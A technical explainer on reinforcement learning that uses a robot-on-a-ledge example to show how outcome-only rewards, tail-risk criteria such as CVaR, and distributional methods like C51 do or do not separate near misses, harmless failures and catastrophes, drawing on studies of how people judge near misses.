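# Telling near misses from catastrophes in reinforcement learning: tail-risk, distributional and severity-weighted objectives

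## How an outcome-only reward hides near misses and catastrophes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The real or simulated world it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot, the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects around it). The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks its action in each state by a rule called a policy. Training gradually changes the policy to favor actions that bring more reward.

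An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the total reward earned. Many methods discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of rewards for self-driving cars, describe the agent's goal as maximising this discounted total. Over a short task, discounting has little effect on the return. Chance has a much larger one, because wheels slip and other drivers do unexpected things, so the same policy can earn a high return in one episode and a low one in the next. Standard reinforcement learning therefore compares policies by their expected return, the average over all the episodes that might occur. A value function gives the expected return from any state onward if the agent keeps to its policy.

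A reward can be given at every step or only at the end of an episode. The second kind, called a terminal reward, depends only on how the episode ended, for instance 1 if a robot reached its goal and 0 if it did not. It is attractive because a designer who can recognise success need not know or specify how to achieve it. But the score does not depend on anything that happened along the way.

### The ledge example

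Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a ravine within a time limit and can take either of two routes. The first runs along a ledge. The robot slips in 10% of episodes there and crosses without trouble in the rest. It falls after 20% of slips; otherwise it recovers its footing and reaches the goal. So 2% of episodes on the ledge end in a fall, and 8% include a slip but no fall. The second route is a long detour on safe ground. The robot arrives in time in 95% of episodes on this route, and in the other 5% it runs out of time and stops, undamaged.

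Together, the two routes produce four types of episode. A clean success ends well without serious danger at any point. A near miss also ends well, but at some point catastrophe had a substantial probability. A harmless failure misses its goal, perhaps narrowly, and does no damage. A catastrophe ends in the severe outcome the designer most wants to avoid, which for the robot is the fall. A danger state is a state from which the current policy has a substantial probability of catastrophe. The moment after a slip is a danger state because the robot then has a one in five chance of falling.

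The threshold for "substantial" is a judgement. Every crossing of the ledge begins with a 2% chance of a fall, so a designer who counted 2% as substantial would call every successful crossing a near miss. With a threshold between 2% and 20%, only successful crossings that include a slip count as near misses.

Some machine-learning papers use "near miss" to mean an attempt that failed but was almost correct, such as a long calculation with one wrong digit at the end. In the terms above, that is a harmless failure. This usage is nearly the opposite of the one here, where a near miss is a success that was almost a disaster.

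With a terminal reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, the episodes score as follows.

| How the episode goes | Type | Ledge | Detour | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, no slip | Clean success | 90% | 95% | 1 |
| Slips, recovers, reaches the goal | Near miss | 8% | 0% | 1 |
| Runs out of time | Harmless failure | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Slips and falls | Catastrophe | 2% | 0% | 0 |

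The ledge has an expected return of 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98, and the detour has 0.95. The ledge is therefore the better policy under this reward, so even an agent with unlimited data and perfect optimisation would settle on it.

The table contains two confusions, which do different kinds of harm. The first is that a time-out and a fall both score 0, so the reward only counts failures. It therefore favors the ledge, which fails 2% of the time, over the detour, which fails 5% of the time, even though every failure on the ledge is a fall and none on the detour is.

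A near miss and a clean success both score 1, though the harm here is less direct. A slip that the robot recovers from does no damage, and slips that end in falls are already counted in the average. The value function also drops to 0.8 just after a slip, because the robot still reaches the goal four times in five. But a state from which the robot has a 20% chance of running out of time also has a value of 0.8, so the value alone doesn't show whether a state is dangerous.

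Giving near misses and untroubled crossings the same score also wastes information when episodes are few. In fifty crossings of the ledge, the chance of no falls is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so in more than a third of such trials every return is 1. The chance of no slips is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a log of slips would almost certainly reveal the danger. A typical set of fifty crossings without a fall includes about four near misses.

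### How people judge lucky outcomes

People who evaluate a decision can usually see how the outcome came about, but experiments suggest that they make poor use of this information. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a mission success, a near miss or a failure. Although participants had the full story, they gave the manager with the near miss ratings similar to those of the manager who succeeded. Both managers' ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

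In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants make choices instead of giving ratings. In one study, everyone received data on past failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. Their materials also include a computer task in which students entered daily operations, with payoffs at stake and estimates of wheel damage to consult. The near-miss information led people to choose a riskier alternative. Dillon and Tinsley favour the explanation that felt risk can differ from calculated risk. After a near miss, the situation felt safer, although people had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers speculate that felt risk comes from association and calculated risk from following rules.

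*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses much as above, as "chance-dependent good outcomes". It excludes last-minute heroic rescues and cases where chance makes things worse, such as narrowly missing a plane. Its studies presented people with hazards that have a long record: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. Across participants with varying real experience of such hazards, those who saw a past near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

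Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" and "vulnerable" readings of a near miss. If a chance pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner can conclude that the house is safe where it stands (the resilient reading) or that it was nearly destroyed (the vulnerable one). By risk communication consultant Peter Sandman's account of the research in *Interpreting near misses* (2014), the resilient reading cuts precautions substantially, while the vulnerable reading leaves people about as likely to take precautions as those who heard of no near miss. So the vulnerable reading mostly removes a false reassurance and does little to make people more careful than they were to begin with.

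Pilots share this tendency with students and householders. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of fellow pilots who took off into doubtful weather without an instrument rating. The participants treated the close calls much like the flights that went safely. Organisations can reduce the tendency. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that, on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010, NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when leaders stressed a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

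Most of this evidence comes from written scenarios and simulated tasks, and people can behave differently in the field. Dillon herself recalls a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of the 1996 hurricane season. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in the response to the later Hurricane Fran and did not find one.

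There is also a reasonable argument that near misses should reassure people. Sandman points out that safety professionals usually have a rough idea of how many near misses a dangerous practice produces for each accident. On the ledge the ratio is four to one, and anyone who knows it can use the number of recovered slips to estimate how many falls to expect. Most people don't know the ratio, so each near miss without an accident gives them evidence about it, and it is rational for them to become less worried. Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and knows of no direct test of it.

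Suppose an observer initially treats every rate of falls per slip on the ledge, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, then sees eight slips in a row end in recovery. Bayes' rule lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 10%. The reasoning is correct, but the estimate is half the true rate of 20%, and eight slips on the ledge have a 17% chance of all ending in recovery. Bayesian updating cannot fully explain the experiments, however. Dillon and Tinsley considered it among the alternatives and found a drop in felt risk that did not require any drop in the estimated probability.

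### Collision penalties in driving

An agent with a terminal reward can confuse near misses with safe outcomes because of how its designer wrote the reward, without any psychological bias. For self-driving cars, the simplest safety term that Abouelazm and colleagues describe is a fixed negative number if the car collides with something and zero otherwise. They cite a dozen earlier works as examples. Designers usually add terms for progress, comfort and traffic rules, but the safety term depends only on whether the car collides.

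When the reward depends only on whether a collision occurs, a bump at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting pedestrians at high speed, and a drive full of near-collisions gets the same safety score as a calmer one.

Designers have worked mainly on distinguishing a minor bump from hitting pedestrians. Some set different penalties for hitting a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed obstacle. Others compute the damage, which is feasible in a simulator but extremely difficult on a real road. A more practical version makes the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed at impact plus 0.5, so that doubling the speed roughly quadruples the penalty at higher speeds, while a touch at almost no speed is still penalized. All of these penalties apply only after a collision, so they don't penalize a drive in which the car narrowly misses a cyclist. Abouelazm and colleagues make this objection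 to both graded and fixed penalties.

Other reward designs account for near-collisions by penalizing danger while it lasts. A common measure is time-to-collision, the seconds until impact if both parties keep their present course and speed. The car receives no penalty above a chosen threshold. Below it, the penalty is either constant or proportional to the inverse of the time left, in which case the penalty at half a second is four times the penalty at two seconds. The review recommends combining a penalty for the collision itself, which can vary with its severity, with a continuous term for risky driving before any collision.

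The continuous term is an example of reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards or penalties that guide the agent before the episode ends. Shaping is often sensible where someone can measure danger as it develops. But the designer must know in advance what danger looks like and must balance each added term against all the others, and Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for doing so. Their survey gives examples of what goes wrong. A car rewarded for distance travelled can collect reward while driving away from its destination. A car stuck behind a fixed obstacle may earn more reward by crashing into it than by waiting, once the accumulated penalties for lack of progress exceed the penalty for a collision.

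In the ledge example, shaping rewards that preserve the ranking of policies may help the robot learn faster, but it still learns to take the ledge. If the shaping rewards change the ranking, the designer has in effect written a new objective, spread across the steps of the episode, and it may be easier to state that objective directly.

Three remedies take this approach. Tail-risk criteria such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) replace the average over all episodes with the average over the worst few per cent. Distributional methods learn a value distribution, which is the full spread of returns that can follow a state and an action, whereas an ordinary value function gives only the mean. Severity weights rate how bad each outcome is, so that a fall can carry a larger penalty than a time-out. Only severity weights change the returns themselves, so under CVaR or a distributional method the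 robot at the ravine still receives only the returns of 0 and 1 that the designer supplied.

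## Tail-risk criteria and what they can distinguish

A risk criterion condenses the probability distribution of the return into a single number, which the agent maximises instead of the mean. Most of these criteria came from finance, where banks need to know how much they could lose on a bad day. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that CVaR has become a standard in banking regulation, and list applications of risk-averse reinforcement learning from autonomous driving to the timing of liver transplants. The formulas below use returns, where higher is better, although finance papers usually use losses. The criteria are also static, meaning they apply once, to the return of the whole episode, whereas a nested criterion applies again at every step.

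### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at risk level α is the α-quantile of the return, which separates the worst α fraction of episodes from the rest. Hau and colleagues define it as the largest number z for which the probability of a return below z is at most α. With the reward of 0 or 1, the chance of a return below 1 is 2% on the ledge and 5% on the detour. At α = 0.10, both chances are below α, so VaR is 1 on both routes. At α = 0.03, only the ledge's chance is below α, so VaR is 1 for the ledge and 0 for the detour.

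VaR marks where the bad tail begins but does not measure how bad the returns in it are. Even if the designer scored a fall at minus one million, the VaR of the ledge at α = 0.10 would still be 1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst α fraction of episodes. At α = 0.10, the worst tenth on the ledge consists of the 2% of episodes that are falls, which return 0, and another 8% that are successes, which return 1, so CVaR is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. On the detour, time-outs make up half of the worst tenth, and CVaR is 0.5.

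The exact definition of CVaR matters here because the tail ends inside a large block of identical returns. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) introduce CVaR with a common shorthand, the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR. For continuous distributions, this equals the tail average. On the ledge at α = 0.10, however, VaR is 1 and no return exceeds 1, so the condition excludes nothing and the shorthand gives the ordinary mean of 0.98. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik condition on returns strictly below VaR, which would give 0 on the ledge, but they restrict this definition to continuous distributions. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) compared several such definitions of expected shortfall, another name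 for CVaR. They found that most agree for continuous distributions, but that for discontinuous ones they can give different results and some lose desirable mathematical properties.

The remedy is to count only as much of the block as the tail has room for. If v is the α-quantile and F(v) is the probability of a return of v or less, the formula in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* comes to

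CVaR = (1/α) × E[R, counting only returns R ≤ v] + (1 − F(v)/α) × v.

For the ledge at α = 0.10 this gives 0.98/0.10 + (1 − 1/0.10) × 1 = 9.8 − 9 = 0.8, which matches the direct count.

A more useful form for optimisation comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Converted from losses to returns, it is

CVaR = the maximum over η of η − E[(η − R)+]/α.

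Here η is a trial threshold, and (η − R)+ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or zero if the return reaches it. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall in every episode already below η, which lowers the objective by the same amount times P(R < η)/α. The objective therefore rises until the probability of falling below η reaches α. The maximising η is the α-quantile, which is VaR, and the maximum value is CVaR.

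Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions and left the discrete case for a later paper. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers that case. For returns of 0 or 1 with success probability p, the maximisation is short enough to do by hand. When η is between 0 and 1, only failures fall short of it, so the expression equals η × (1 − (1 − p)/α). If failures are rarer than α the bracket is positive and the best choice is η = 1; otherwise the best choice is η = 0. Values of η outside this range do no better. The result is

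CVaR = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

The formula also lets an optimiser adjust the threshold and the decision together, without working out VaR first, and it works on a sample of outcomes as well as on a known distribution. VaR is much harder to optimise from samples because it can have many local optima. Rockafellar and Uryasev tried their method on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and government bonds, with normally distributed returns. With such returns, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR gives the same portfolio, provided the constraint on average return is binding. The choice among them matters more when the distribution is lopsided, as when a robot nearly always succeeds but occasionally falls into a ravine.

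Hau and colleagues give another equivalent form, in which CVaR is the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.10, the factor is ten, so the adversary would raise the chance of a fall on the ledge from 2% to 20% and the chance of a time-out on the detour from 5% to 50%. This again gives a CVaR of 0.8 for the ledge and 0.5 for the detour. At α = 1, the adversary can change nothing, so CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst return with nonzero probability.

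### Exponential and spectral criteria

CVaR ignores everything above the tail. The exponential criterion, also called entropic, has no such cut-off. It is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

where β is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. Since exp(−βR) grows quickly as the return falls, bad episodes have a disproportionate effect on the average. The logarithm and the division by −β convert the result back into units of return. For small β the criterion is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. For very large β it approaches the worst possible return.

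The appropriate β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the ranking of policies as doubling β. Hau and colleagues also study entropic value at risk, which removes this dependence. The user picks a risk level α, and the criterion is the maximum over β of the exponential criterion plus log(α)/β. It too has an adversarial form, which caps the distribution's total departure from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than the growth of each probability.

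Spectral criteria are weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels, with positive weights that sum to 1. For example, a criterion can put half the weight on the mean (CVaR at α = 1) and half on CVaR at α = 0.05. The weight a spectral criterion gives to each part of the distribution never increases from the worst returns to the best. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) notes that plain CVaR is the special case with a weight of 1/α in the tail and zero elsewhere. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) describes a wider family, in which the criterion takes the worst result over a set of such averages rather than using just one average.

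### What coherence requires

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sound measure of risk should have, and called measures that satisfy them coherent. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) states them for rewards, with the added convention that a return of zero scores zero:

- Monotonicity: if one return is at least as high as another in every circumstance, its score is at least as high.
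- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Superadditivity: the score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

VaR violates superadditivity, the idea that pooling two risks should not make them worse. Suppose two robots cross the ledge independently and α = 0.03. Each robot falls in 2% of crossings, so each has a VaR of 1, and their VaRs add up to 2. But the chance that at least one robot falls is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, which exceeds 3%, so the VaR of their combined return is only 1.

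CVaR passes the same test. At α = 0.03 it is about 0.33 for each robot and 0.99 for the pair. The adversarial form shows why CVaR always passes. The pair's CVaR is the average combined return under the permitted change of probabilities that makes it lowest, and this average equals the sum of the two robots' averages under the same change. Each robot's average is at least its own CVaR, because CVaR is the lowest average that any permitted change can produce. The pair's CVaR is therefore at least the sum of the robots' CVaRs. The other three properties hold because averages have them and taking the lowest average preserves them.

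Spectral criteria are coherent because the CVaRs they combine are coherent. Under these criteria, when two returns always rise and fall together, the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores, since neither return can offset the other. The exponential criterion is monotone and translation-invariant, but its dependence on the scale of rewards violates positive homogeneity, and it can also violate superadditivity.

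These properties make optimisation well behaved and help a criterion treat combined risks sensibly. They constrain how the criterion uses the numbers it receives, but don't guarantee that those numbers describe the outcomes well, so a designer can choose a coherent criterion and still train a robot to take the ledge.

### Outcomes with the same return

All of these criteria are law-invariant, meaning that two random returns with the same probability distribution get the same score (*Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, 2012). According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), all the coherent measures commonly used in practice have this property.

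These criteria therefore cannot distinguish outcomes with the same return. On a third route, for example, the robot could never fall but run out of time in 2% of episodes. Under a reward of 0 or 1, this route has the same distribution of returns as the ledge. VaR, CVaR at every risk level, the exponential criterion at every β and every spectral criterion would then give this harmless route the same score as the one with fatal falls.

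A stronger result holds when the return can only be 0 or 1. Any monotone, law-invariant criterion then scores a policy with success probability q at least as high as one with a lower success probability p. To see why, let U be a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Let X equal 1 if U is below p and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way using q. Y is never lower than X, so by monotonicity it scores at least as high. X and Y have the same distributions as the two policies' returns, so by law invariance the policies receive the same scores as X and Y.

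The mean return is the probability of success, so any monotone, law-invariant criterion ranks policies in the same order as the mean, except that it may give equal scores to policies with different means. Changing α or β, or inventing a new criterion with these two properties, therefore cannot reverse the ranking of two policies.

In the ravine example, the mean score is 0.98 for the ledge and 0.95 for the detour. CVaR widens the ledge's lead to 0.8 against 0.5 at α = 0.10, and to 0.6 against 0 at α = 0.05. The lead then shrinks as α falls further, until both routes score 0 at α = 0.02 and below. Such ties also leave a learner with no gradient to follow. The exponential criterion at β = 1 gives 0.97 for the ledge and 0.92 for the detour. Failure is the only bad outcome this reward reflects, so a more risk-averse agent has more reason to take the ledge, which has fewer failures.

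Some of the usual reasons for using CVaR depend on catastrophes having the lowest returns. Muni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that improves its average travel time by accepting a small probability of collision, and Lim and Malik describe CVaR as more sensitive to rare but catastrophic outcomes. When a harmless failure has the same return as a catastrophe, CVaR is sensitive to failures in general, and the harmless ones can make up most of the tail because they are more frequent.

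The argument assumes monotonicity, so a criterion that lacks it, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, could behave differently. With a multiple of 2, a policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes scores 0.10 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08, while a policy that never succeeds scores 0. This reverses the ranking by the mean, but the reversal is hardly useful because it favors the policy that never succeeds. At the ravine, the ranking stays the same because the ledge has both the higher mean and the lower variance.

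Giving up law invariance is more promising. Artzner and colleagues showed that any coherent measure can be written as the lowest average return across a set of scenarios. A designer could include a scenario in which a slip is k times as likely to end in a fall. Under that scenario, the ledge would succeed in 1 − 0.02k of episodes, while the detour, where the robot never slips, would still succeed in 95%. Once k exceeds 2.5, the detour scores higher even though every return is still 0 or 1. But the designer has to single out falls and decide how much more they should count, and it is simpler to put that information in the reward.

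### Giving a fall a lower return

Suppose a success still returns 1 and a time-out 0, but the designer lowers the return for a fall. The detour's scores stay the same because it has no falls. The ledge's scores change as follows.

| Criterion | Detour | Ledge, fall = 0 | Ledge, fall = −1 | Ledge, fall = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| VaR, α = 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
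| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.88 | −1.20 |

When a fall scores −1, the ledge still has the higher mean, 0.96 to the detour's 0.95. The ledge also ranks higher by CVaR at α = 0.10 and 0.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev list three common levels, corresponding to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and the detour ranks higher only at α = 0.01.

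For any α of 0.05 or more, CVaR ranks these two routes exactly as the mean does. Every episode that returns less than 1 fits inside the worst 5%, and the rest of the tail consists of successes. CVaR is then 1 − (1 − mean)/α, which is an increasing linear function of the mean. For α between 0.02 and 0.05, time-outs fill the detour's tail and its CVaR is 0, while the ledge's CVaR is 1 − 0.04/α, which is negative when α is below 0.04. At 0.02 and below, the ledge's tail contains only falls. CVaR therefore ranks the detour higher at every α below 0.04 and the ledge higher at every α above it.

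The exponential criterion switches at a particular degree of risk aversion. The detour scores higher when the average of exp(−βR) is larger on the ledge, that is, when

0.98e^(−β) + 0.02e^β > 0.95e^(−β) + 0.05.

Writing u for e^β and multiplying through by 100u turns this into 2u² − 5u + 3 > 0, or (2u − 3)(u − 1) > 0. Since β is positive, u is greater than 1, so the condition becomes u > 1.5. The detour is therefore better when β is above ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

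If a fall returns −5, the ledge's mean return drops to 0.88, below the detour's 0.95, so an agent doesn't need risk aversion to prefer the detour. The preference switches when a fall returns −1.5, where both routes have a mean of 0.95. A fall then returns 2.5 less than a success, which matches the factor of 2.5 in the stress scenario above.

A lower return for a fall can thus partly substitute for greater risk aversion, and vice versa. At α = 0.05 or above, the return for a fall must be below −1.5 for the detour to be the better choice. At α = 0.04 it must be below −1, and at α = 0.03 below −0.5. At α = 0.02 or less, any negative return is enough. With a small enough α, the designer therefore doesn't have to judge how much worse a fall is than a time-out, while at larger α the size of the difference matters. In either case the designer must still give a fall the lower return, because the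 criterion can only amplify a difference that the reward already contains.

With α as small as 0.01, CVaR fails to separate the detour from a hopeless version of it that runs out of time in 99% of episodes, because both score 0. A spectral criterion that puts 95% of the weight on the mean and 5% on CVaR at α = 0.01 can separate them. With a fall scored as −1, the ledge gets 0.95 × 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.862, the detour gets 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the hopeless detour gets only about 0.01. At the ravine, even a 1% weight on the tail would put the detour ahead, because the mean scores of the ledge and the detour are so close.

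### A robot in a crowd

*Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) includes a simulation that suggests what happens when CVaR is applied to a reward that carries little information about collisions. A robot had to cross an area with ten moving pedestrians who could not see it. An episode ended when the robot reached its goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time. The robot earned reward for progress towards the goal, up to a total of 1, and lost 0.02 for each step. A collision had no explicit penalty, but by ending the episode it prevented the robot from earning any remaining progress reward and also stopped the step penalties.

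The researchers first trained a neural network to maximise the mean reward. They then retrained its last layer separately for each of three objectives: the mean, CVaR over the worst 25% of episodes, and a criterion from cumulative prospect theory. This theory models human choice by assuming that people give extra weight to rare outcomes and judge gains and losses from a reference point. The researchers tested each version in 5,000 runs.

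As its objective required, the CVaR version had a higher 1% quantile of reward than the version trained on the mean (−0.03 against −0.17). But it reached the goal without a collision in only 2.8% of runs, compared with 29.4% for the mean version and 34.3% for the prospect-theory version. Its runs lasted 8.6 time steps on average, fewer than the robot needs to cover the distance at full speed, so most of its failures were probably collisions rather than time-outs. A run that ends early in a collision has a mediocre return, but can still score higher than a long run with little progress.

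In the prospect-theory version, the researchers made the reference point move with the robot's progress so that a quick collision would not earn undue credit. This gave the version an advantage because its objective used information about the episode beyond the total reward, which a law-invariant criterion applied to that total cannot do.

The experiment is only suggestive about CVaR because Markowitz and colleagues estimated the direction of each update from noisy comparisons between batches of episodes and changed only one layer of the network. The CVaR version may therefore have been far from the best policy for its own objective. Optimizing the mean was also unsafe, with the robot failing in about 70% of runs. Still, the CVaR objective would not have steered the robot away from a collision that scored better than a slow, safe run.

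### Near misses

Lowering the return for a fall separates catastrophes from harmless failures. It does nothing for near misses, which still return 1.

The robot slips in exactly 10% of ledge crossings, with 2% ending in falls and 8% in near misses. The worst tenth of episodes (α = 0.10) need not consist of these slips, because near misses tie with clean successes. The tail includes all the falls, but any successful crossings can make up the remaining 8% of episodes in it, and CVaR is the same whichever ones do.

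On a second ledge, the robot slips in only 2% of crossings and never recovers. Both ledges have 98% successes and 2% falls, but 8% of episodes on the first are near misses and none on the second are. Every static criterion in this section still scores the two equally, whatever return the designer gives to a fall, because it penalises a policy for its probability of disaster and not for near misses.

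Whether that is a fault depends on how well the designer knows the probabilities. If they are exact and a recovered slip does no damage, the two ledges are equally dangerous, and a penalty for near misses would count the same danger twice. But the ledges differ if conditions can change. Suppose rain makes recovery harder, so that half of the slips on the first ledge end in a fall. The rate of falls there rises from 2% to 5%, while on the second ledge it stays at 2% because the robot never recovered there. The near misses were a sign of how much safety on the first ledge depended on successful recoveries.

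A designer who wants near misses to count has to record them in the return. If a near miss returned 0.5, the mean for the ledge would be 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.94 with falls still at 0, and the detour would have the higher mean without any extra penalty for falling. At α = 0.10, the ledge's tail would consist of exactly the episodes with a slip, and its CVaR would be 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the detour. But this requires a sensor or an observer that can detect slips, and a judgement about how much a recovered slip should lower the return.

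The returns alone do contain some sign of the danger, but only from partway through an episode. After a slip, a fall is ten times as likely as it was at the start of the crossing. A static criterion uses only the distribution of returns at the start, which combines episodes that include a slip with all the others.

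## Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of returns that can follow each state and action, instead of only their average. Researchers had long used such estimates for special purposes such as risk-averse control. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that agents should routinely learn the whole distribution of returns. Such an agent has a separate distribution for every state, including the state just after a slip, which a static criterion does not evaluate.

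### The distributional Bellman equation

Most value functions rest on Bellman's equation: the value of an action is the expected reward for the step plus the discounted expected value of whatever comes next. The distributional version removes the expectations:

Z(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′).

Z(x, a) is the random return after action a in state x, R is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. The equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution, although their values can differ in any single episode.

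If a fall from the ledge scores −1 and there is no discounting, we can apply the equation backwards from the end. After a slip, the return is 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. After a step without a slip, the return is always 1. The agent slips 10% of the time from the start of the ledge, so the return distribution there gives the first case a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9. The return from the start is therefore 1 with probability 0.98 and −1 with probability 0.02.

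Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy and a discount factor γ below 1, repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the true distributions. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent improves its policy while learning the distribution. The mean still converges to the best achievable value, but the distribution may not converge. In one of their examples, two actions have the same mean but different spreads, and a particular tie-breaking rule makes the estimate alternate between the two distributions forever. The ravine has such a tie if a fall returns −1.5, because both routes then have a mean of 0.95. The estimated distribution at the start state could then alternate between one that contains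 falls and one that contains only time-outs, with no change in the mean. This would not affect an agent that maximises the mean, but it would make the distribution an unreliable safety signal for an engineer.

### The distribution after a slip

The table below compares the states in the ledge example, with a fall counted as −1. The third row adds a state on safe ground where the robot has a 40% chance of running out of time.

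| State | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ledge | 1 (98%), −1 (2%) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Just after a slip | 1 (80%), −1 (20%) | 0.60 | −1 |
| Safe ground, short of time | 1 (60%), 0 (40%) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Safe ground, plenty of time | 1 (100%) | 1 | 1 |

After a slip, the return distribution shows the danger before the episode ends. The mean also drops, from 0.96 to 0.60, but it is the same for a robot in danger of falling as for one that is only short of time. The distribution distinguishes the two cases because it represents the probability of a return of −1 separately from that of a return of 0.

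Separating falls from time-outs again depends on the designer scoring a fall below a time-out. If both return 0, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and the mean determines the whole distribution. Even a perfectly learned value distribution would then give no more information than the ordinary value function.

When falls have their own score, the designer can find near misses without a slip sensor by checking the lowest CVaR in each successful episode. In a clean crossing of the ledge, the CVaR never goes below 0.80, while in a near miss it reaches −1. This works only if the learned distributions are accurate and the robot's state includes some trace of the slip, such as its tilt or speed.

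Knowing the distribution does not by itself make the agent more careful. If it still maximises the mean, it takes the ledge, because the ledge has a mean return of 0.96 and the alternative has 0.95. The distribution at the start of the crossing also does not show near misses, which can be detected only during the episode.

### How a near miss changes the estimate

Suppose the robot slips, recovers and reaches the goal. A Monte Carlo method moves its estimate for the start of the ledge toward the return of the finished episode, which is 1. A clean crossing has the same return, so the near miss counts as more evidence that the ledge is safe.

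A bootstrapped method instead uses its current estimate for the next state as the target. After a step that ends in a slip, the target is the slip state's whole distribution, with its 20% chance of −1. After a step without a slip, the target is 1 for certain. The near miss therefore lowers the estimate for the start even though the episode ended well. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps only the mean, has the same advantage, because it passes back 0.6 where Monte Carlo passes back 1. The distributional version also shows that the missing 0.4 comes from falls.

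The bootstrapped target and the Monte Carlo return both average 0.96 over many crossings, but the bootstrapped target has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.28 for the Monte Carlo return. Monte Carlo therefore needs about 5.4 times as many crossings for the same precision.

That figure assumes the algorithm already has an accurate estimate of how dangerous a slip is. The advantage disappears if all its data on slips comes from the same crossings. After fifty crossings with five slips and no falls, simple averaging puts the chance of a fall after a slip at zero, and bootstrapping carries that underestimate back to the start. Bootstrapping helps when the algorithm also has data on slips from other places. For example, a robot that has slipped hundreds of times on a low practice ledge with the same footing only needs to learn how often it slips on the high ledge.

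### Fixed bins

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution for every state, so practical methods approximate it. Bellemare and colleagues represented the range of returns with evenly spaced values and trained a neural network to output a probability for each one. Their algorithm, C51, is named after the 51 values in its best-known version. For each observed step, C51 multiplies every value by the discount factor and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed values, so C51 splits each result's probability between the two nearest fixed values, in proportion to closeness, and trains the network to match the resulting distribution.

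In the Atari experiments, C51 used return values from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. The return of −1 for a fall lies halfway between −1.2 and −0.8, so C51 would give half of its probability to each. This split preserves the mean but increases the spread. At the slip state, CVaR at α = 0.2 is still −1, but at α = 0.1 it becomes −1.2, which is worse than any return the robot can actually get. Discounting repeats this blurring at every step. Bellemare and colleagues noticed that many learned distributions looked almost Gaussian even though the games were deterministic, and suspected that this blurring was the cause.

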